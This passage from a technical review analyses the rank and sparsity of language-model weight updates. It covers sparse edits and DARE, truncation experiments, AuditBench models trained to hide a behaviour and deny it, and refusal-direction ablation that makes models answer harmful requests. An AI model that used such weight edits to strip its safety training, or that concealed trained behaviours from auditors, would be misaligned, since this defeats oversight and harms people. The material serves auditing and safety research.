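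If we scale the entries so that their mean square is 1, the fraction of them larger than t in absolute value is (2/π)∫ₜ^∞K₀(s)ds, and those entries hold this share of the energy:

(2/π)[tK₀(t) + ∫ₜ^∞K₀(s)ds + t²K₁(t)]

Here K₀ and K₁ are modified Bessel functions, which appear because K₀ describes the distribution of a product of two Gaussian numbers. The largest 1% of entries, those above t ≈ 3.6, hold 21% of the energy, compared with about 8% in a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers.

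Suppose we keep only the largest entries of the intended rank-one update and set the rest to zero. Because the update is proportional to G, the fraction of the effect that remains equals the fraction of the energy that remains, which we call e. The truncated update has √e times the original norm. If we scale it back up to the original norm, it produces √e of the intended effect. To get the full effect, we must multiply the remaining entries by 1/e, which raises the norm to 1/√e times the original.

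| Entries kept | Number of weights | Effect as it stands | Effect at equal norm | Scaling for full effect | Norm after that scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 10% | 1,680,000 | 68% | 83% | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| Largest 1% | 168,000 | 21% | 46% | 4.7× | 2.2× |
| Largest 0.1% | 16,800 | 4.5% | 21% | 22× | 4.7× |

The same 1% of weights therefore delivers a fifth of the effect, nearly half of it or all of it, depending on how far we let the surviving entries grow. Someone who tested only the first version could report that sparse edits fail, and someone who tuned the scale could report that they work. (Karamat and Chamon, who keep the largest entries of a calculated change, have measured what this does to refusal in real models.)

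Scaling up has side effects that ⟨G, Δ⟩ doesn't measure. A 1% edit with the full effect has 4.7 times the energy of the original update. The part along the intended pattern uvᵀ has the same energy as the original, and the remainder, with 3.7 times that energy, lies outside the pattern. To first order, this remainder doesn't affect the behaviour that S measures, but it changes the model's response to inputs that the original update would not have affected. The edit's norm is also a little more than twice the original, and in Qi and colleagues' tests, doubling the norm made the first-order prediction noticeably worse. Every weight in the edit moves by at least 17 times the typical change in the original update, so the edit should be easier to find in a list of the largest differences.

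### Choosing what to hold equal

We could also compare the two kinds of update at an equal number of free parameters. A rank-one update to this matrix changes all 16.8 million weights but has only 8,191 free parameters. Its two vectors contain 8,192 numbers, and one of these is redundant because doubling u and halving v leaves the product unchanged. A sparse edit with 8,191 adjustable entries would cover 0.05% of the matrix. In the worked example, it would produce 2.7% of the rank-one update's effect without rescaling and 16% when scaled to the same norm.

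Even this comparison favours the sparse edit, because it leaves out the bits needed to record which entries change. At 16 bits per number, the rank-one update takes about 131,000 bits. A sparse edit of the same size can change only about 4,500 weights, because each position takes roughly 13 more bits. It would produce 1.7% of the rank-one update's effect, or 13% if scaled up to the same norm.

People who compress fine-tuned models have found that they can discard most of the update's precision. *Dynamic Base model Shift for Delta Compression* (2025) describes BitDelta, which replaces every entry of an update with its sign and multiplies the result by the average absolute size of the entries. A general update then takes one bit per weight. But the signs of a rank-one matrix also form a rank-one matrix, because the sign of each entry is the sign of uᵢ times the sign of vⱼ, so our example would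 need only 8,191 bits and one scale factor. This crude version would deliver 41% of the effect as it stands and 64% at equal norm, more than the largest 168,000 entries at full precision.

When the gradient is close to rank one and its directions are spread across many coordinates, a rank-one update does much better than a sparse one at equal norm, equal parameters or equal bits. The sparse update does better when the gradient is unstructured, and 900 well-chosen weights then match a rank-one update with 8,191 parameters.

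### Updates that are both sparse and rank one

The worked example assumes that u and v are spread out. A block's share of the energy in uvᵀ is the share of u's energy in its rows times the share of v's energy in its columns. If 40 entries of each vector hold half its energy, the 1,600 weights where they cross hold a quarter of the update's energy, though they make up only 0.01% of the matrix. Changing only those weights, scaled to the same norm as the full update, has half the full update's effect. At the other extreme, if all the entries of u and v have the same absolute size, the largest 1% of entries in uvᵀ hold only 1% of the energy. To match the full update's effect, an edit to that 1% would need changes 100 times as large, which would give it ten times the full update's norm.

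A change to one column of a matrix is exactly rank one, because it multiplies a single input coordinate by a vector, whatever that vector's values. In the MLP matrix that writes to the residual stream, each column determines what one neuron adds to the stream. A column of our square matrix has 4,096 weights, or 0.02% of the total. If changing one column changes refusal, the result supports the claim that a rank-one update is enough to do so, and it also refutes the claim that sparse edits are insufficient.

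Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, worked out how far a matrix can be both sparse and low-rank. They wanted to recover a sparse matrix and a low-rank matrix from their sum. This is impossible if the low-rank matrix has only one nonzero entry, because that entry could belong to either part. It also fails if the sparse matrix fills one column, because that column could cancel a column of the low-rank matrix and leave no sign that the two were separate.

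They define two quantities for any matrix M. The first, ξ(M), looks at matrices built from M's row and column spaces, limits their largest singular value to 1, and asks how large a single entry can get. It is small when M's singular vectors are spread out. The second, μ(M), looks at matrices whose nonzero entries lie only where M's do, limits those entries to 1, and asks how large a singular value can get. It is small when the nonzero entries are few and well scattered. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that for every nonzero matrix

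ξ(M)μ(M) ≥ 1

so no matrix can make both small. The reason is short. M itself belongs to both families, so ξ is at least M's largest entry divided by its largest singular value, and μ is at least the same ratio turned upside down.

This inequality is too weak to serve as an argument against sparse edits. For a typical spread-out rank-one matrix of width 4,096, ξ is at most about 0.12, so the inequality implies only that some row or column has at least eight or so nonzero entries, when in fact every entry is nonzero. The inequality also concerns exact matrices, whereas a sparse edit only needs to have enough effect on one behaviour.

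The recovery results are more useful. If μ of the sparse part times ξ of the low-rank part is below 1/6, both can be recovered exactly by a standard optimisation that minimises a weighted sum of the sparse part's absolute entries and the low-rank part's singular values. For a rank-one part of width 4,096, the simplest form of this condition allows at most five sparse entries in any row or column, even when the entries of each singular vector all have the same magnitude. Later work relaxed the condition a great deal. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, proved exact recovery under suitable assumptions even when the sparse part changes a fixed fraction of all the entries by any amount. *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers* (2010) also allows a fixed fraction, without assuming that the positions are random, if the low-rank part has spread-out singular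 vectors.

We could therefore separate a scattered edit from a diffuse low-rank one if the update contained nothing else. *Compressive Principal Component Pursuit* (2012) mentions an extension that tolerates small dense noise, but the tail of weaker directions in Altaf's updates holds most of their energy, so it is too large to count as small noise.

### Dropping weights at random

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) seems to show that almost any small set of an update's entries can stand in for the whole update. It introduced a method called DARE, short for "drop and rescale", which sets a randomly chosen fraction p of the entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With 90% of the entries set to zero, the fine-tuned models in the paper performed about as well as before. At 99%, a 70-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics still did well, but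 its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed.

They attribute this to the rescaling, which keeps every output the same on average. In the terms used here, it keeps the expected value of ⟨G, Δ⟩ the same for any G. But DARE also raises the expected energy of the update by a factor of 1/(1 − p). When p is 99%, the surviving weights have about ten times the norm of the original update, compared with 2.2 times for the largest 1% in the worked example.

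The extra energy is noise. If we apply DARE at 99% to the rank-one update in the worked example, an input at right angles to v, which should produce no change, produces a scattered output about 16% as large as the response to v itself. Most of a typical input lies at right angles to any one direction, so this can easily exceed the signal. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, derived a bound on this error for each output number. For p above one half, the error is, with probability at least 1 − γ, no more than

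√(2 ln(2/γ)) × √(p/(1 − p)) × √(Σⱼ(Δᵢⱼxⱼ)²)

The middle factor is 3 at p = 0.9 and about 10 at p = 0.99. The last factor grows with the size of the update.

Both predictions hold up. On BERT, an older and much smaller language model, Deng and colleagues found that DARE at 99% cut accuracy on a sentiment test from 90% to 51%, which is close to guessing. Multiplying the remaining changes by roughly 30 instead of 100 brought accuracy back to about 86%. The smaller factor loses some of the intended effect but adds less noise. As for the size of the update, Yu and colleagues took a 13-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned from Code Llama and calculated its update from the earlier Llama 2 instead. This made the update far larger, and dropping only 10% of it reduced the model's score on a coding test from 63% to zero.

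Yu and colleagues also tried keeping the largest entries, which usually worked worse than dropping entries at random. Rescaling made the results worse still. With 70% of the entries gone, 7-billion-parameter models solved 46.7% of a set of mathematics problems without rescaling and 0.4% with it. This is probably because Yu and colleagues multiplied by 3.3, the factor for random dropping, which makes the change about three times too large. The largest 30% of the entries hold about 78% of the energy if the entries are Gaussian and 93% in our rank-one example, so the right factor is between 1.1 and 1.3. The drop in accuracy from rescaling is therefore evidence against using a factor of 3.3 and not against keeping the largest entries.

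*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) also disputes the original explanation of DARE, but on different grounds. It argues that random dropping is sufficient but not necessary, and that the changes need only be random with respect to the products GᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ. This fits the first-order approximation, where S depends on the sum of those products. Rescaling entries independently of their products leaves the sum about the same, while shrinking entries with positive products and enlarging those with negative products changes it. This argument explains only the average effect, and the failures that Deng and colleagues report come from the noise around that average.

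None of these tests measured refusal, but they show that many different small subsets of a fine-tuning update can preserve a skill if the scale is right and the update is small. This makes it less likely that sparsity alone would prevent a change in safety behaviour.

### Sparsity depends on the axes

If we rotate the axes of the input and output spaces, an update σuvᵀ becomes σ(Ru)(Qv)ᵀ, where R and Q are the rotations. Rotations preserve lengths and right angles, so the singular values don't change, but the number of nonzero entries can. The 3×3 example near the beginning, 9uvᵀ, has nine nonzero entries, but in axes that lie along u and v its only nonzero entry is a 9. Conversely, a change to one weight becomes a change to every weight in almost any other set of axes. The best rank-one gain, ρσ₁(G), is therefore the same in all axes, but the best k-entry gain depends on which axes we use.

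Choi, in *Secret Coordinates*, asks whether a developer could use this to make a published model harder to alter. The proof concerns a toy model with two linear layers and d features between them. Someone who knows the original axes can adjust each feature separately with a diagonal matrix of d numbers. The developer publishes the model with the features randomly rotated, which doesn't change its outputs. If the adjustments add up to zero, the best diagonal edit in the published axes captures on average only 2/(d + 2) of the energy of the intended edit, or 0.05% for d = 4,096. Each new diagonal entry is a weighted average of all the old ones, so the positive and negative adjustments almost cancel. An editor free to choose any 4,096 entries, on or off the diagonal, would typically capture only about 0.4%. However, the rotation doesn't change the rank of the intended edit, and Choi notes that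 it doesn't hinder an ordinary low-rank adapter of sufficient rank.

We have less freedom to choose a basis in real models than in the toy one. We can rotate the residual stream if we ignore normalisation. An MLP, however, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so we can reorder its neurons but generally cannot mix them. An MLP matrix that writes to the stream therefore has arbitrary axes on its output side and fixed ones on its input side. An edit to one neuron's column stays within that column however we rotate the stream. But after a rotation, an edit to 100 weights scattered over 100 columns becomes an edit to all the weights in those columns, about 410,000 in a matrix of width 4,096, even though the model computes exactly the same thing.

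## What survives when an update is cut to its strongest direction

The algebra of small changes shows when one direction could be enough. Testing whether it is enough for a finished fine-tuning update means keeping only the update's strongest direction and running the model. This test is necessary because the update may be too large for the first-order approximation, and most of its energy usually lies outside that direction.

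### The truncation experiment

The experimenter subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get each matrix's update, takes the update's singular value decomposition, keeps only the largest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds it to the original matrix. The experimenter then runs the same tests on the model with rank-one updates and the fully trained model.

Truncation keeps one direction for each matrix. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with seven large matrices in each, so its truncated update has 252 directions. Describing them takes about 2.7 million numbers, compared with about seven billion in the matrices themselves. If the truncated update still works, that shows only that the 252 directions are enough when applied together.

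Some experimenters also rescale the truncated update to the Frobenius norm of the full update. For example, an update with two nonzero singular values, 4 and 3, has a norm of √(16 + 9) = 5. Truncation leaves a norm of 4, so rescaling multiplies the remaining piece by 5/4. The full update changes the output by 4 for an input of length one along v₁, and by 3 for one along v₂. After truncation and rescaling, those changes become 5 and 0.

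In general, the scaling factor is the square root of the stable rank. For the instruction update that Altaf measured in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the factor would be about 3 to 11, depending on the type of matrix. Evaluating a rescaled rank-one model therefore shows whether a direction is enough at several times its trained strength.

### Reasoning gains from reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence that rank-one updates can preserve performance comes from models that learned to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) cut the updates of such models, which had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, to rank one and rescaled them. On average, the rank-one models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' performance. With three of the training algorithms, they scored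 higher than the fully trained models on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems.

The paper describes this as recovering over 99% of the gains, but its measure is the rank-one model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's accuracy. A model can score well on this measure before it has learned much. In one run, the model scored 70.3% on MATH-500 after a tenth of its training and 81.0% at the end, so the early version already had 87% of the final accuracy. A rank-one model at 99% would keep about 92% of the improvement made after that point. The paper's most prominent comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it keeps the strongest 1% of directions, or about 41 in a matrix of width 4,096, rather than only one.

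A smaller experiment avoids the problem with the ratio. Cai and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to play Kuhn poker, a very simple card game, by playing against itself. In test games against one of Google's Gemini models, its win rate rose from 3% early in training to 65% at the end, and the rank-one version won 62% of its games. The poker training also raised the full model's score on MATH-500 from 45% to 77%, and the rank-one version scored 77% too.

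The size of the rank-one update matters as well as its direction. When Cai and colleagues increased the size, performance rose quickly and then levelled off, and the best result came at about 0.7 times the norm of the full update. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied similar models in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* and consider the strongest piece too small to have an effect without rescaling. They found that the first singular value stands out clearly but that the long tail behind it holds almost all the energy, which fits the near-full rank other researchers have found in such updates. The strongest direction can be enough for reasoning even though it accounts for little of the change in the weights.

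Truncation worked much less well on models trained by supervised fine-tuning or by distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one's answers. These models needed many more directions to approach their full performance. Ye and colleagues' explanation for the success of rank one in reinforcement learning can't account for this difference, because it relies on each token contributing a rank-one gradient, which is equally true in supervised training.

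The difference may have more to do with the size of the updates. Cai and colleagues found that the supervised and distilled updates had norms 10 to 100 times as large as those from reinforcement learning. A rescaled rank-one update has the same norm as the original, so it would concentrate this large change in one direction in each matrix. Some of the failures might come from that concentration rather than from the missing directions. Testing the supervised models with rank-one updates scaled to several norms would help to separate the two explanations.

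### Whether the direction stays fixed, and what adapters do to it

Cai and colleagues claim that early checkpoints can come close to predicting the final model. They found that the vector u₁ changes almost linearly as accuracy improves, and extrapolated from this trend. Using the first 40% of a training run, they predicted a model that averaged 53.3% on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.4% for the fully trained one. With a different algorithm, the averages were 49.4% and 51.5%.

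Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) dispute the linearity in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*. They fitted straight lines to the strongest directions in the first ten checkpoints of four models and predicted the next five. For more than half of the parameters, the prediction was worse than guessing the average value. Predicting later checkpoints is a harder test than fitting existing ones, especially when u₁ has thousands of coordinates and the run has only a few dozen checkpoints. However, Cai and colleagues' extrapolated models performed well, so errors in most individual weights may not affect accuracy much.

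Chen and colleagues also found that the strongest direction became more dominant early in training and was more dominant in adapters than in full fine-tuning. Their "energy ratio" is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all singular values, without squaring, so it differs from the top-1 energy share. In the made-up 100×100 update used earlier to compare measures of rank, the strongest direction has 24% of the energy but an energy ratio of only 6.6%.

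Part of the difference in this ratio between adapters and full training comes from the adapters' limited rank. An adapter of rank 8 has at most eight nonzero singular values, so its ratio can't fall below 12.5%, while a full random matrix of width 4,096 has a ratio of about 0.06%. The rank limit doesn't explain why the adapters' ratios kept growing during training, so that growth is better evidence that the adapters concentrated their changes in one direction.

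### What rank-one models lose

A model can keep its mathematical ability and still change in other ways. Ye and colleagues tested fully trained and rank-one models outside mathematics on SafetyBench (multiple-choice questions about safety), MMLU (general knowledge) and IF-Eval (instruction following). The table gives each score before and after truncation.

| Model | SafetyBench | MMLU | IF-Eval |
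|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 77.4 → 73.2 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 78.2 → 74.6 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 82.3 → 78.5 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 38.7 → 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 86.6 → 82.2 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 53.4 → 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 54.9 → 51.1 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 52.0 → 55.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 45.2 → 66.1 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 60.9 → 57.7 |

Safety scores fell by about four points in four of the five models. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve safety and general knowledge while the strongest one carries reasoning. But in their results, the strongest direction seems to do some of the damage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model from which Qwen2.5-7B-R1 was made, scored 78.3 on SafetyBench. It has none of the weaker directions either, so their absence alone can't explain why the rank-one model scored only 73.2. The enlarged strongest direction must have lowered the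 score, and in the full update the weaker directions may have compensated for it. Or the damage may come mostly from the rescaling. Testing an unscaled rank-one model would help to distinguish these two explanations.

The Llama model is the exception, with a safety score that rose 21 points after truncation. It had gone through two rounds of supervised training as well as reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues suggest that truncation removed some of the forgetting caused by the supervised rounds, though they doubt that the model's reasoning would survive. Multiple-choice answers don't show whether a model refuses harmful requests, so these results don't establish how truncation affects refusal.

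Ye and colleagues also tried truncating the update during training. Every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated update with its rescaled strongest direction and continued from there. On a set of number puzzles, the truncated models earned much lower rewards in training than normally trained ones but did almost as well on new puzzles. In normal training, the weaker directions apparently helped mainly with the training puzzles. The safety scores of the truncated models fell noticeably too.

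### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

Truncation might also separate two things that a model learned at different stages. AuditBench is a set of 56 fine-tuned models, all of them adapters, for practising safety audits. Each model was first trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and then trained not to admit to it.

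In an exploratory test in 2026, experimenters cut every adapter to rank one and gave each model 15 general prompts about quirks it might have. They passed the replies to GPT-5, which suggested ten possible behaviours, and counted a success if one of the ten was correct. The success rate was between 85% and 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For models that had learned from example conversations, it was 18% to 38%, close to what other auditing methods achieve. Truncation readily exposed overt behaviours, such as deferring to users, but did poorly on those that appear only in particular situations.

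The test depends on a model's ability to describe itself. Before they were trained to deny their behaviour, models in the first group admitted to it 59% of the time and those in the second group only 10.5%. A truncated model that still had the behaviour but couldn't describe it would often count as a failure, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the behaviour survived.

These adapters were also unusually well suited to rank-one truncation. In the adapter plotted in detail, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction held at least half of the energy. In the full fine-tuning updates that Altaf measured, it held only 4% to 8%. On a different model, with 52 hidden biases instead of one behaviour, rank-one truncation exposed none of the biases, and keeping two or three directions exposed three of them.

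The experimenters suggest that the strongest direction encodes the behaviour and the weaker ones encode the denial, but they haven't verified this. Truncation also makes the update smaller, and the denial training might be the first thing to fail when an update shrinks. Scaling the whole adapter down to the truncated version's norm, without removing any directions, would test that explanation.

### Removing a shortcut with the tail

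In fully fine-tuned classifiers, the unwanted behaviour seems to depend on the weaker directions of the update. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, trained three models with between half a billion and seven billion parameters on four tasks where a model can learn to rely on shortcuts. One task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. Toxic comments in the training data often mention particular identity groups, so a model can learn to treat such mentions as a sign of toxicity. Sun and Troitskii measured reliance on the shortcut by comparing accuracy on examples where it works with accuracy on examples where it gives the wrong answer.

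Keeping only the strongest 5% to 20% of directions, without rescaling, shrank the gap by 23% to 68% in all 12 combinations of model and task, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. A 68% reduction is about threefold, which is less than the reduction of up to fivefold claimed in the abstract for the toxicity task. In a matrix with 1,000 directions, 5% to 20% is 50 to 200 directions, so the experiment supports compressing an update but not cutting it to rank one.

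Keeping random directions worked less well than keeping the strongest ones, so the order of the directions matters. Training adapters of rank 16 to 256 on the toxicity task didn't produce the same benefit as truncating an unrestricted update. The shortcut could therefore be learned in whatever directions an adapter had, whereas unrestricted training appeared to leave much of it in directions that truncation could remove.

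Truncation also moves a model part of the way back to its original weights, and this alone could weaken a shortcut. To show what a complete return looks like, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review in a training set and to none of the positive ones. The fine-tuned model relied on the marker and classified about 51% of a balanced test set correctly, compared with 87% for the original model. As they removed directions, accuracy rose and the gap fell until the model was close to the original. On the four natural tasks, the gap fell while accuracy stayed almost level, which is better evidence that truncation removed the shortcut selectively. They acknowledge that some of the improvement on those tasks may come from a partial return to the original.

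Together with AuditBench, this result is a reason not to assume that strong directions are good and weak ones bad, since truncation seemed to keep the hidden behaviour in one case and kept the intended task in the other. Sun and Troitskii point out that someone could use the same procedure to remove safety training if it happened to depend on the weaker directions.

### Factual edits that start at rank one

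Edits made with ROME, the method that treats a matrix as a memory of keys and values, need no truncation. *O-Edit* (2024) gives the update for a single fact as

ΔW = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ (λKKᵀ + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹

Here k* is the key for the subject, v* is the value that produces the new answer, K contains the keys of other facts, and λ sets how strongly to protect them. The first factor is a column and the other factors multiply to give a row, so the update has exactly one direction. The formula also covers a single edit with MEMIT, a related method that can change many facts at once.

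Let C = λKKᵀ and s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. Under the formula, the edit moves the matrix's output for k* a fraction s/(1 + s) of the way from the old value to v*. Raising λ lowers s, so protecting other facts more strongly weakens the edit. ROME in its original form requires the output to move the whole way. The read direction is proportional to C⁻¹k* rather than k*, which turns it away from patterns that many other keys share. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) explains that the dot product of any other input k with the read direction determines how strongly the edit acts on k.

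A successful ROME edit shows that one direction in one matrix is enough to change a model's answer, which is a stronger result than success with 252 directions. But the change is very narrow, and changing a general tendency such as refusal could take more than one direction.

An inspector who has the original weights can undo a rank-one edit by subtraction. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to reverse edits without the original weights. They decomposed the whole edited matrix, W + ΔW, expecting a strong edit to appear among its top directions. In GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, the strongest direction closely matched the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B the similarity was only 0.20, and the next few directions matched better.

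They then removed the strongest directions and checked the model's next-token prediction for 310 edited facts. The table shows how often the original answer returned and how often the edited answer remained.

| Model | Original, 1 removed | Edit, 1 removed | Original, 15 removed | Edit, 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 7% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J 6B | 32% | 61% | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 95% | 80% | 6% |
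| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% | 63% | 25% |

A rank-one update can therefore be spread over several directions of the edited matrix, because it mixes with the original weights. Removing those directions also removes part of the original matrix, which may be why the edited answers disappeared more often than the original answers returned.

Youssef and colleagues used a trained decoder, rather than the singular directions, to find out what an edit had changed. They made 600 edited versions of a matrix and trained one layer of the model to output the new answer for each version from the same meaningless input. On new edits, the decoder identified the new answer in 89% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the model and editing method. Accuracy was at least 85% on types of fact absent from its training. An inspector would need to know roughly which matrix to examine and which method the editor had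 used, but would not need to guess the fact.

### Sparsity inside the strongest directions

A factual edit may need only a few directions and only a few of the entries within each. In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) calculated MEMIT updates for 500 facts in Llama-2 7B and kept only 20% of the entries. The edits worked about as well as before, whether the entries kept were the largest or chosen at random.

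Li and Chu then kept an update's strongest directions, set all but the largest entries of each singular vector to zero, rescaled the vectors to their original length, and multiplied them back together. Over 500 successive edits, this preserved performance better than leaving the updates alone or deleting individual entries from them. Each resulting piece still has rank one, but it changes only the weights whose row and column both match nonzero entries in the vectors.

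Thinning the two vectors of a rank-one update keeps almost as much of its energy as choosing individual weights freely. In the earlier example of a spread-out rank-one update, the largest 1% of entries held 21% of the energy, but those entries would generally not form a rank-one matrix. Keeping the largest tenth of the entries in each vector also leaves 1% of the weights, and these form a rank-one block that holds 19% of the energy.

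Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, used a similar idea to undo some edits while keeping others. They hypothesise that each edit depends on only a few entries in the dominant singular vectors of the edited matrix. Their method multiplies each entry of those vectors by a factor between 0 and 1, trained to undo the chosen edits while changing as little else as possible.

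In one test, researchers made 100 ROME edits to GPT2-XL and tried to undo 50 of them. The model then gave the original prediction for 96% of those 50 facts and kept the edited prediction for 74% of the others. On Llama 3 8B, the figures were 76% and 84%, but for MEMIT edits to the same model they fell to 59% and 55%. Simply editing the facts back preserved more of the other edits in these three tests, though it often did worse on a second dataset.

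These results show that adjusting individual entries can partly separate the edits. They don't establish that each edit is sparse, because the factors could separate the edits by changing many entries slightly. Counting the factors that end up near zero would test sparsity more directly.

### Whether the strongest direction is necessary

When a rank-one model performs well, its directions are sufficient for the behaviour at the chosen size. They are necessary only if the behaviour disappears when they are removed from the full update. Sun and Troitskii came closest to this test in a fine-tuned model. When they removed the strong directions of the toxicity update and kept the weak ones, accuracy collapsed. But their mildest test still removed the top tenth of the directions, so we can't infer from it what would happen if only the strongest were removed.

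Some evidence suggests that the strongest direction is replaceable in reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues tested other single directions from the same updates, and several of the stronger ones also improved reasoning substantially, though less than the strongest. Ye and colleagues trained rank-one adapters and found that their cosine similarity to the strongest direction of a full update was close to zero, so training can apparently arrive at quite different rank-one updates for the same task. For two rank-one matrices, this similarity is the cosine between their write directions times the cosine between their read directions, so it is near zero if either pair is nearly perpendicular. In this comparison, the write directions were more alike than the read directions.

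A ROME edit has only one direction, so deleting that direction restores the original matrix exactly. But if a harmful fine-tuning update has several directions that push towards the same behaviour, deleting the strongest may not repair the model, because the others may be enough to sustain the behaviour.

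## Refusal and the dispute over a separate safety subspace

The experiments in the previous section started from a finished weight update and tested the effect of its strongest direction. Most research on refusal has started instead from the model's activations. Researchers find a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then test whether refusal depends on it.

### A direction that controls refusal

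Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They computed each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average residual-stream vector on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. When they removed this direction from the stream, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One version of Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results suggest that the direction is both necessary for refusal and enough to trigger it.

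The evidence that refusal needs the direction is weaker for Llama 2. In a test with 159 harmful requests, removing the direction from the 70-billion-parameter version gave an ASR of 62.9% without the model's default system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) but only 4.4% with it. The 7-billion-parameter version had ASRs of 79.9% without the prompt and 22.6% with it. Qwen 72B's default prompt made almost no difference, with ASRs of 79.2% without it and 78.0% with it. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but Arditi and colleagues found that its wording alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Llama 2 apparently has some other way to withhold harmful answers when given these instructions.

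It is less clear whether the direction exists before safety training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared published checkpoints from successive stages in the training of OLMo 2 1B. The base model rarely refused, and removing its candidate direction changed almost nothing. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every harmful request, and removing the direction reduced its refusals, with larger reductions at later stages. But the base model had few refusals to lose, so we cannot tell from this test whether it already had a direction for harmfulness that later training connected to refusal.

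### Removing a direction and adding one

Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream. Removing the part of its output that lies along r gives W′ = W − rrᵀW, so the weight update is

ΔW = −r(Wᵀr)ᵀ

This is a rank-one update. Its read direction is Wᵀr, rescaled to length one, and its magnitude is the length of Wᵀr. Both differ from matrix to matrix, but the write direction is always r, up to sign, so the combined update still has rank one if we put the matrices side by side to form one wide matrix. In the truncated updates in the previous section, each matrix had its own write direction. An inspector with the reference model could look for a write direction shared across the matrices.

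Adding the direction differs from removing it. For an input x, removal changes the output by −(r·Wx)r, which cancels the output's component along r, whether positive or negative. If r = (1, 0), removal turns the outputs (3, 4), (−3, 4) and (0, 4) all into (0, 4), while adding 5r turns them into (8, 4), (2, 4) and (5, 4). Replacing r with −r reverses the addition but doesn't affect the removal, because rrᵀ stays the same.

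The added vector also doesn't depend on the input, so it acts like a constant term rather than an update of the form σuvᵀ. The two experiments by Arditi and colleagues are therefore not the same weight edit with opposite signs. Reversing the sign of the removal would give W + rrᵀW, which doubles an output's existing component along r and leaves an output with no such component unchanged.

### How many directions refusal has

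Removing one direction can disable refusal even if refusal has several dimensions. For example, if refusal depends on two perpendicular directions and every harmful request has components (1, 1) along them, removing the average direction leaves (0, 0). If half of the requests instead have components (2, 0) and the other half (0, 2), the average is still (1, 1), but removing its direction leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have half the original squared length. A matrix with the requests' components as its rows has stable rank 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Removing one direction should therefore work less well when different requests rely on different directions.

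There is evidence that refusal in real models has several dimensions. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found multiple refusal directions that work independently of one another. They describe these as concept cones, where a cone contains every mixture of a few directions with positive weights.

Nakamura measured the dimensions by running the base and chat versions of three models on the same 200 harmful requests and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Nakamura defined rank as the number of singular directions that hold 95% of the energy in this difference. This is the rank of a difference in activations, not of a weight update.

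This comparison usually gives the chat model its input in a chat template, which adds markers to show who is speaking, but gives the base model plain text. The difference between their activations then includes the effect of the markers. Giving both models the template reduced the measured rank from about 46 to 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 34 to 17 in Gemma 2 9B, and from 34 to 16 in Qwen2.5 7B. This correction may introduce a smaller error, because the base model has not learned what the markers mean.

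Even the corrected rank is hard to interpret. Most of the energy comes from an average shift that harmless requests also produce. After subtracting the average shift across the harmful requests, Nakamura needed 76 to 80 directions to capture 95% of the energy. Low rank also isn't specific to safety. Differences between English and French text, or between questions and statements, had only about two to three times the rank of the safety shift.

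Matching the templates did not recover the refusal direction either. The cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the strongest direction of the corrected difference was 0.34 in Llama, 0.39 in Gemma and 0.18 in Qwen. When Nakamura also subtracted the average shift on 200 harmless requests, the similarities rose to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.50. Counting the dimensions of a change therefore requires a different correction from finding the direction specific to safety.

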